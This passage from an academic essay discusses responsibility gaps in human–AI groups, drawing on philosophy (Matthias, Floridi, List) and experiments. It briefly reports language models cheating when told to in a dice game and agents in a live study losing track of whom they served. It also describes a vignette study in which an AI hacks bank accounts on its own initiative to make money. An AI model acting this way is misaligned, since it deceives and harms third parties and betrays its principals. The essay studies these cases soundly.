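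Shapira and colleagues set out to show that serious failures can happen, and did not estimate how often they do. Human actions prompted most of what the agents did, and the researchers did not compare the agents with human assistants in the same positions or with agents doing the same jobs for cooperative users. The cases therefore don't show how much of the trouble came from the agents and how much from the people testing them.

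### Where the behaviour comes from

When a mixed group behaves unusually, the machine may have changed what the people do, the people may have changed what the machine does, or the behaviour may arise only when the two interact. To separate these explanations, researchers need at least three kinds of group doing the same task: people only, machines only, and both together. It also helps to vary what people believe about their partner independently of how the partner behaves.

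In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 copies and mixed pairs. Partners took turns describing abstract figures so that the other could pick the right one from a set of ten. In the last of five blocks, pairs of people were right 93 percent of the time, GPT-5 pairs about 99 percent and mixed pairs about 70 percent. Mixed pairs should have scored about 96 percent if each partner contributed as well as in a pair of its own kind.

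The problem clearly arises only from the combination, since neither people nor GPT-5 had it when paired with their own kind. People tended to compare a figure to something familiar, such as a dancer, while GPT-5 described its shapes. Instructing GPT-5 to write more like a person improved accuracy a little, but mixed pairs still did much worse than pairs of people. The failure looks more like a poor fit between two ways of describing things than a sign that the mixed pair is an additional agent. The task has no moral content, but the same misfit could harm patients if it occurred when a doctor and a program handed over a case.

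The other experiments lack at least one of these comparisons.

| Experiment | People only | Machines only | Belief about partner varied separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Köbis and colleagues | yes | no | yes, for written instructions |
| Shirado and Christakis, colouring | yes | no | yes |
| Shirado and Christakis, cooperation | yes | no | yes |
| Anwar and Georgalos | only with talk every round | no | no |
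| Godazgar and colleagues | yes, every group | no | yes |
| Mutzner and colleagues | no | no | yes |
| Jones and colleagues | yes | yes | no |
| Shapira and colleagues | no | no | no |

The evidence is strongest for machines changing how people behave. Shirado and Christakis programmed the bots' rules in advance, so any change in how people played with one another had to come from the people. The dial in the dice game also changed what people asked for. The label experiments show that a belief about machines can change how people treat a partner even when no machine is present.

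There is less evidence that people change machines, because few of these experiments let the machine vary. The language models in the dice game cheated when people told them to, but this shows that they followed an instruction, not that working with people changed them. Researchers could test for such an effect in the live study by having another program send the agents the same requests. If the agents still lost track of whom they served, working with people would not be the cause.

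A full test of dishonesty would vary whether a person or a model gives the instruction and whether a person or a model carries it out. Köbis and colleagues tested people instructing people and people instructing models, which leaves models instructing people and models instructing other models. If a model with a profit target also gave vaguer instructions and got more cheating as a result, we would not need the human wish to avoid feeling dishonest to explain the pattern.

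## Who is responsible when no member is at fault

In the dice game, there was a person to blame for each lie because somebody always wanted the extra money, but many harms have no such person. Philosophers call it a *responsibility gap* when a harm seems to call for someone to be responsible but nobody is, or nobody is responsible enough.

List takes an example of this problem from Pettit. In 1987 the passenger ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found terrible safety procedures and sloppiness at every level of the company. Yet the legal proceedings never held anyone responsible on a scale that matched the disaster, because they focused on individuals rather than treating the company as a responsible agent.

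List adopts a definition from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, on which a responsibility gap occurs when three conditions hold:

1. A merely minimal agent does something. (A minimal agent can act, but does not count as a bearer of responsibility.)
2. Nobody else is fully responsible for it.
3. If a normal human being had done the same thing, that person would have been responsible.

The ferry company fits the definition if we regard it as a minimal agent. It ran an unsafe ship, no individual seemed to carry enough of the responsibility, and a single person who ran the ship that way would have been grossly negligent.

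The first condition excludes natural disasters and the hospital's queue, which has no goals and so is not even a minimal agent. Any gap in the hospital must therefore involve something an agent did, such as the scheduling program's decision to give a room to somebody else. Whether the third condition is met depends on what the imagined human knows. A clerk who could see every patient's language and waiting time, and who passed over the same people every day, would be responsible for the delay, but a clerk who saw only whose assessment was complete would not.

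Some apparent gaps exist only because investigators cannot find out who did what. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* proposes calling these "epistemic responsibility gaps", to distinguish them from cases in which control over a machine lies in the wrong place. Better records help with epistemic gaps. List mentions Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka's proposal to fit robots with an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder, which would record what the robot sensed and its internal state. But even a perfect recording of the scheduling program would not close the gap if everyone involved had acted reasonably.

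### Machines that learn

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that learning machines make such gaps unavoidable. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and choosing freely among alternatives. With an ordinary product, the operating instructions pass control from the maker to the user. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because users don't expect candles to explode.

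Machines that learn upset this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, the elevators in an office tower adjust their own settings to the traffic in the building. They leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the meeting he misses costs his firm a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevators developed their settings from the building's traffic after they went into service. The delay isn't an ordinary defect either, because the elevators learn by trial and error, and the manufacturer could not rule out every error without also ruling out the learning.

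List agrees that machines can create responsibility gaps, but he doubts that unpredictability alone excuses their makers. He doesn't develop the point, but another of Matthias's examples supports it. A program screens patients for lung cancer where no specialist is available, and its makers have tuned it to miss as few cancers as possible, even though this produces more false alarms. Suppose it gives a false alarm to 3 percent of healthy patients. Nobody can predict which patients these will be, but anyone who uses the program on 10,000 healthy people should expect about 300 false alarms. The makers don't control who gets a false alarm, but they have considerable control over how many people do, and they can be responsible for imposing that risk.

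Matthias replies that a statistic is no guarantee against errors, so we cannot use it to decide who is responsible for a particular one. That is true, but the responsibility gap is smaller than he suggests. If the risk was too high, or the makers concealed it, somebody is at fault. Matthias allows that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling learning elevators without an adequate warning. If the risk was reasonable, a careful human pathologist might have made the same mistake without being to blame, so Himmelreich's third condition fails. The error is then an accident, and Matthias accepts that accidents happen with simpler machines too. If a technician on Earth steers a vehicle into a hole on Mars because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay, nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost.

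### Faultless responsibility

In *Faultless responsibility*, Floridi (2016) sets aside the question of fault. Suppose Alice and Bob each intend a different action, and the two actions together cause a disaster that neither intended. If people are responsible only for what they intend, nobody is responsible for the disaster. Floridi starts instead with the people who suffer the result. If they are worse off than they should be, somebody has to change something, whatever anyone intended.

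Floridi compares a society to an artificial neural network, which is made of layers of simple units. Each unit combines the signals it receives, giving some more weight than others, and passes the result to the next layer. Engineers train the network by back propagation: they compare its output with the output they want, then work backwards through the layers and adjust the weights that contributed to the error. In a society, the input is history, which includes past choices and circumstances. The units are people, programs and hybrid agents that react to this input and to each other. The output is a good or evil result, and he sends responsibility for it backwards through the network, as engineers do with corrections.

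His procedure has five steps, which a hospital could apply to its waiting times as follows:

1. **Identify the distributed action.** Patients who need an interpreter wait longer than others with the same injuries.
2. **Identify the network that caused it.** This includes the two programs, their suppliers, the doctors, and the manager who employs only one interpreter.
3. **Make every agent in the network fully responsible.** An agent can escape by showing that it was not involved.
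4. **Correct the action.** The hospital might hold a room until the interpreter is free.
5. **Repeat until the result is acceptable.**

The third step resembles strict liability, the legal rule that makes some people, such as keepers of animals and operators of nuclear plants, liable for damage even if they were not careless. The law has also used strict liability to make corporations answer for their employees, but Floridi leaves responsibility with the agents rather than transferring it to the network. This suits the procedure, because a network changes only when its members change what they do. It also lets Floridi assign responsibility for the queue without supposing that the queue is an agent.

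The comparison with neural networks does not support making everyone *equally* responsible. Consider a single unit with output *y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, where the *x*'s are its inputs and the *w*'s are the weights. If the desired output is *t* and engineers measure the error as ½(*y* − *t*)², each weight changes in proportion to

(*y* − *t*)*x*ᵢ.

Back propagation corrects each weight according to its influence on the error. With inputs of 3 and 1, the first weight receives three times as much correction as the second, and with inputs of 3 and 0, the second receives none. Floridi's third step instead assigns full responsibility to every agent.

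### Three cyclists and four boats

One of Floridi's two examples from Dutch law is a rule about cycling. Two cyclists may ride side by side if they endanger nobody, but three may not. In 1948, the Dutch Supreme Court held each of the three entirely responsible for the offence, not just the one who joined the other two, because any of them could easily have put things right. Cyclists therefore have a reason to watch for anyone joining them, as well as to avoid joining a pair.

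On the river Merwede, up to three boats may moor side by side outside the harbours. In 1931, after a fourth boat had moored next to three others, a court ruled that only the fourth was responsible, because the other three would have found it much harder to correct the situation.

The court treated the two cases differently because the parties differed in how easily they could have put things right. Causal involvement cannot explain the difference, since every cyclist and every boat was necessary for the offence. A cyclist who could drop back but keeps riding three abreast is at fault in the ordinary way, so the first case is a poor example of faultless responsibility. In the second, the court declined to impose such responsibility on the three boats that had done nothing wrong.

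### Unfairness and excessive caution

It seems unfair to hold people fully responsible for a result they neither intended nor foresaw. Floridi accepts that this is unfair in tragic situations, where people can find themselves responsible for something they could not have prevented. In other situations, he thinks announcing the rule publicly makes up for at least part of the unfairness. If all the agents know the rule, and know that the others know it, they can restrain themselves and each other before any harm occurs.

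Telling people that they will be held responsible helps only those who can act on it. Floridi concedes in a note that a successful executive can oppose a boss's immoral plan more easily than a young employee can. If nobody can foresee the combined effects of the three rules, the hospital's doctors would gain little from knowing that they will answer for those effects.

Floridi also says that his scheme is meant to prevent evil and encourage good, not to blame or punish. This makes the scheme much less unfair, but it then no longer fills the gap that worried Matthias. Requiring a doctor to help repair the schedule doesn't settle whether she deserves blame. Holding the scheduling program responsible can mean little more than having engineers modify it. Yet Floridi also describes the agents in the network as blameable, and he needs a further argument for that.

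He expects that the more people are responsible for an evil, the more likely some of them are to urge caution. But in the AI software teams that Srinivasan and colleagues tested, telling every programmer this was not enough. Groups of people might react differently.

Floridi's scheme could also make people too cautious. A prudent cyclist might never ride beside anyone, in case a third person turned up, and a reckless cyclist could then make prudent riders leave the road by joining them. If herders were fully responsible for the ruin of a shared pasture after using it once, nobody would dare to use it. Floridi answers that reckless people would still be individually responsible for their recklessness, that the two careful cyclists can complain to the third about the fine, and that insurance can encourage reasonable risks. He also suggests dividing responsibility according to how easily each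 agent could have avoided the harm. For example, two cyclists riding to a locksmith with their bicycles chained together should bear less responsibility than the person who joins them.

This last suggestion improves the proposal but changes it a great deal. Full responsibility for everyone becomes only a starting point, and each agent's final share depends on what it could have done. An agent that could have done nothing might have a share of zero, and if every agent's share is zero, the responsibility gap returns.

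### What the members answer for, and what is left

List begins with fewer people than Floridi does. In his view, people answer for what a group or an AI system does only if they played one of three kinds of role:

- **Enacting.** They carried out the action or operated the system, knowingly and without coercion.
- **Authorising.** They approved it, for example as a director, owner or regulator.
- **Designing.** They set up the organisation or built the system.

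A cleaner who prepares the hospital's rooms for the next patient is part of the causal chain that produces the delays. Under Floridi's default rule, she is fully responsible until something overrides that rule. List would not hold her responsible at all, because she did not run, approve or design the schedule. The board that bought the scheduling program and the supplier that wrote it did play relevant roles, so they may bear some responsibility.

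These people's shares of responsibility may add up to less than the harm seems to call for. List would assign the rest to the organisation or the AI system itself, if it can make moral judgements and has the necessary information and control. In the ferry case, this would have meant holding the company responsible and penalising it, for example by seizing some of its assets or withdrawing its licence.

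A large harm does not always require a large amount of guilt, so the claim that some responsibility is left over needs care. A moment's inattention can kill many people, but the inattentive person is no worse than others who were equally careless and lucky. Himmelreich's third condition offers a better standard than the number of deaths, namely how responsible a single person would be who had done everything the company did. In the ferry company's case, that person would probably be very responsible, and more so than any junior employee. An individualist will say that the directors had the job of making the whole operation safe and that their negligence accounts for the difference. Whether any responsibility is left for the company then depends on what its directors knew and could have changed.

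Before holding a system responsible, one has to establish that it is capable of bearing responsibility. List argues that the lack of anyone else to hold responsible does not establish this, since a hurricane is not guilty of the damage it causes, even if hardly any human being is at fault. Holding a simple robot responsible would likewise remove the gap in responsibility only in name, because the robot's abilities would be the same as before.

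When a system is not fit to bear responsibility, List suggests making its owners or operators strictly liable for the harm it does. This would give them a reason to make it as safe as possible and to insure against the remaining risk. He would allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if each system was fit to bear responsibility or a legal representative took full responsibility for it. Storrs-Fox would try to prevent the responsibility gap from arising by placing people where they can influence what the group does.

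Strict liability determines who should pay. The hospital can compensate a patient for a wait that nobody could have foreseen without admitting wrongdoing, just as an insurer can replace a stolen bicycle without being to blame for the theft. The responsibility gap remains for anyone who thinks a guilty party owes the patient an apology.

### Gaps and diffusion in a decision tree

Computer scientists have tried to detect responsibility gaps from the structure of a decision alone. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) consider agents who each act once, in a fixed order, knowing all the earlier choices. An agent is responsible for a bad outcome if it had an action that would have prevented the outcome whatever the later agents did. When a bad outcome occurs, there is a responsibility gap if no agent is responsible and diffusion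 of responsibility if more than one is.

One of their examples concerns an innocent prisoner on death row. In many American states, a clemency board votes first, and the governor can spare the prisoner only if the board supports it. This gives three possible courses of events.

| Board | Governor | Outcome | Who could have guaranteed a good outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Cannot overrule the board | Execution | Nobody |
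| Supports clemency | Refuses | Execution | The governor |
| Supports clemency | Grants it | Prisoner lives | (No bad outcome) |

If the board refuses, the governor can no longer save the prisoner. The board could not have guaranteed his survival either, because the governor might have refused even with the board's support. By this definition, nobody is responsible for the innocent prisoner's death.

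The order in which members decide can affect who is responsible. Ann, Bob and Charles enter a dance competition in which a woman and a man from each team must appear in the same colour. Each can wear red, white or blue. If they choose at the same time and the colours do not match, there is a responsibility gap, because none of them could have guaranteed a match. If Ann chooses first, then Bob, then Charles, both men are responsible for a failure, because each could have copied her colour. If Ann chooses last, she alone is responsible, because she could have matched either man.

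The definition captures the power to prevent something, which differs from fault. In another example, a driver brakes at a yellow light, and a lorry behind him is too heavy to stop and hits his car. Only he could have guaranteed that there was no collision, by driving on, so he alone is responsible by this definition, although he was trying to obey the law. If the clemency board refused out of spite, most people would blame it, but it would not be responsible by this definition, because the governor might have refused as well. Jiang and Naumov take their definition from the principle that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt stated this principle in order to reject it, arguing that someone who acts for his own reasons can be responsible even if something else would have made him do the same thing anyway.

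Jiang and Naumov's main results show how hard it is to check a decision procedure for gaps and diffusion. If 30 agents each choose yes or no, there are more than a billion possible combinations, so Jiang and Naumov study procedures described by a compact logical formula instead of a complete table. A procedure has no gaps if, *for every* course of events that ends badly, *there is* an agent with an alternative action that would have led to a good outcome *for every* later choice by the others. Conditions with this pattern belong to a class called Π₃. The condition for having no diffusion needs only the first two layers ("for every" and "there is"), so it belongs to the class Π₂. Jiang and Naumov prove that each check is as hard as any problem in its class. If standard conjectures about computation are right, no method can do either check quickly for every procedure.

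Checking for both problems at once is only Π₂, which is, surprisingly, easier than checking for gaps alone. The proof helps explain why. If every bad outcome has exactly one responsible agent, then the first agent who can guarantee a good outcome must make a choice that settles whether the outcome is good or bad. Otherwise a later agent could sometimes prevent the harm too, and both would be responsible.

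A hospital should hesitate to adopt the absence of diffusion as an ideal. Suppose a pharmacist and then a nurse can each stop a wrong dose. If both let it through, both are responsible, so the procedure has diffusion. The hospital could remove the diffusion by taking away the nurse's power to intervene. That would make it clear whom to blame, but it would also let more wrong doses reach patients.

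The definition also doesn't require agents to know about the problem. If the hospital's manager could have ended the delays by hiring a second interpreter, and the supplier could have ended them by having the program hold a room, then both count as responsible, even if neither knew that the delays existed. The formal account therefore counts too many agents as responsible, while List's might count too few.

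### Whom people blame

In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) presented 628 people across three studies with stories about driving, medicine and war. In each story, a person and a machine acted independently and contributed to a harm. Participants blamed an agent more if it had violated a norm, and the increase was about the same for people and machines. In the third study, the more participants blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other.

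Other studies do find that blame depends on who is human. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* describes a survey of almost 5,000 people about cars that a human and a machine drive together. When both made mistakes that led to an accident, respondents blamed the human driver more than the machine.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied who gave an instruction and how much it left open. In their stories, one agent tells another to make money, and the second hacks into bank accounts. Participants in Britain and the United States rated each agent's blame from 0 to 100.

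| Instruction | Who did the hacking | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human says to make money | AI, on its own initiative | 50 | 74 |
| Human says to hack banks | AI, as instructed | 87 | 47 |
| AI says to make money | Human, on own initiative | 94 | 26 |
| AI says to hack banks | Human, as instructed | 87 | 57 |

Study participants blamed an AI that hacked banks on instruction much less than a human who did the same. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI as less free to refuse. When the AI chose the method itself, however, participants gave it most of the blame, and they blamed the user less than a user who had ordered the crime.

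*A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (Tok, Powell and Guellaï, 2026) examined 36 studies of what leads people to see machines as moral agents. Few of the studies measured this directly, so the review also relies on indirect signs such as blame. Human-like behaviour, the machine's appearance, the observer's age, culture and the setting (a military one, for instance) can all affect this judgement. Overall, people seem to credit machines with "partial" or "incomplete" moral agency.

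These findings do not settle who is responsible, because blame can change while everything relevant to responsibility stays the same. A friendlier face, for example, does not give a robot moral judgement. In another of Carro and Lagnado's experiments, the story described the AI as two parts, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. The user again asked only for money, but average blame for the user was 28 instead of 50. Carro and Lagnado say their work describes how people judge, not how they should.

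Such studies can still show where people are likely to misjudge responsibility. Blaming one agent need not excuse another, but if people treat blame as a fixed quantity, a patient who becomes angry with the scheduling program may stop asking why the manager hired only one interpreter.
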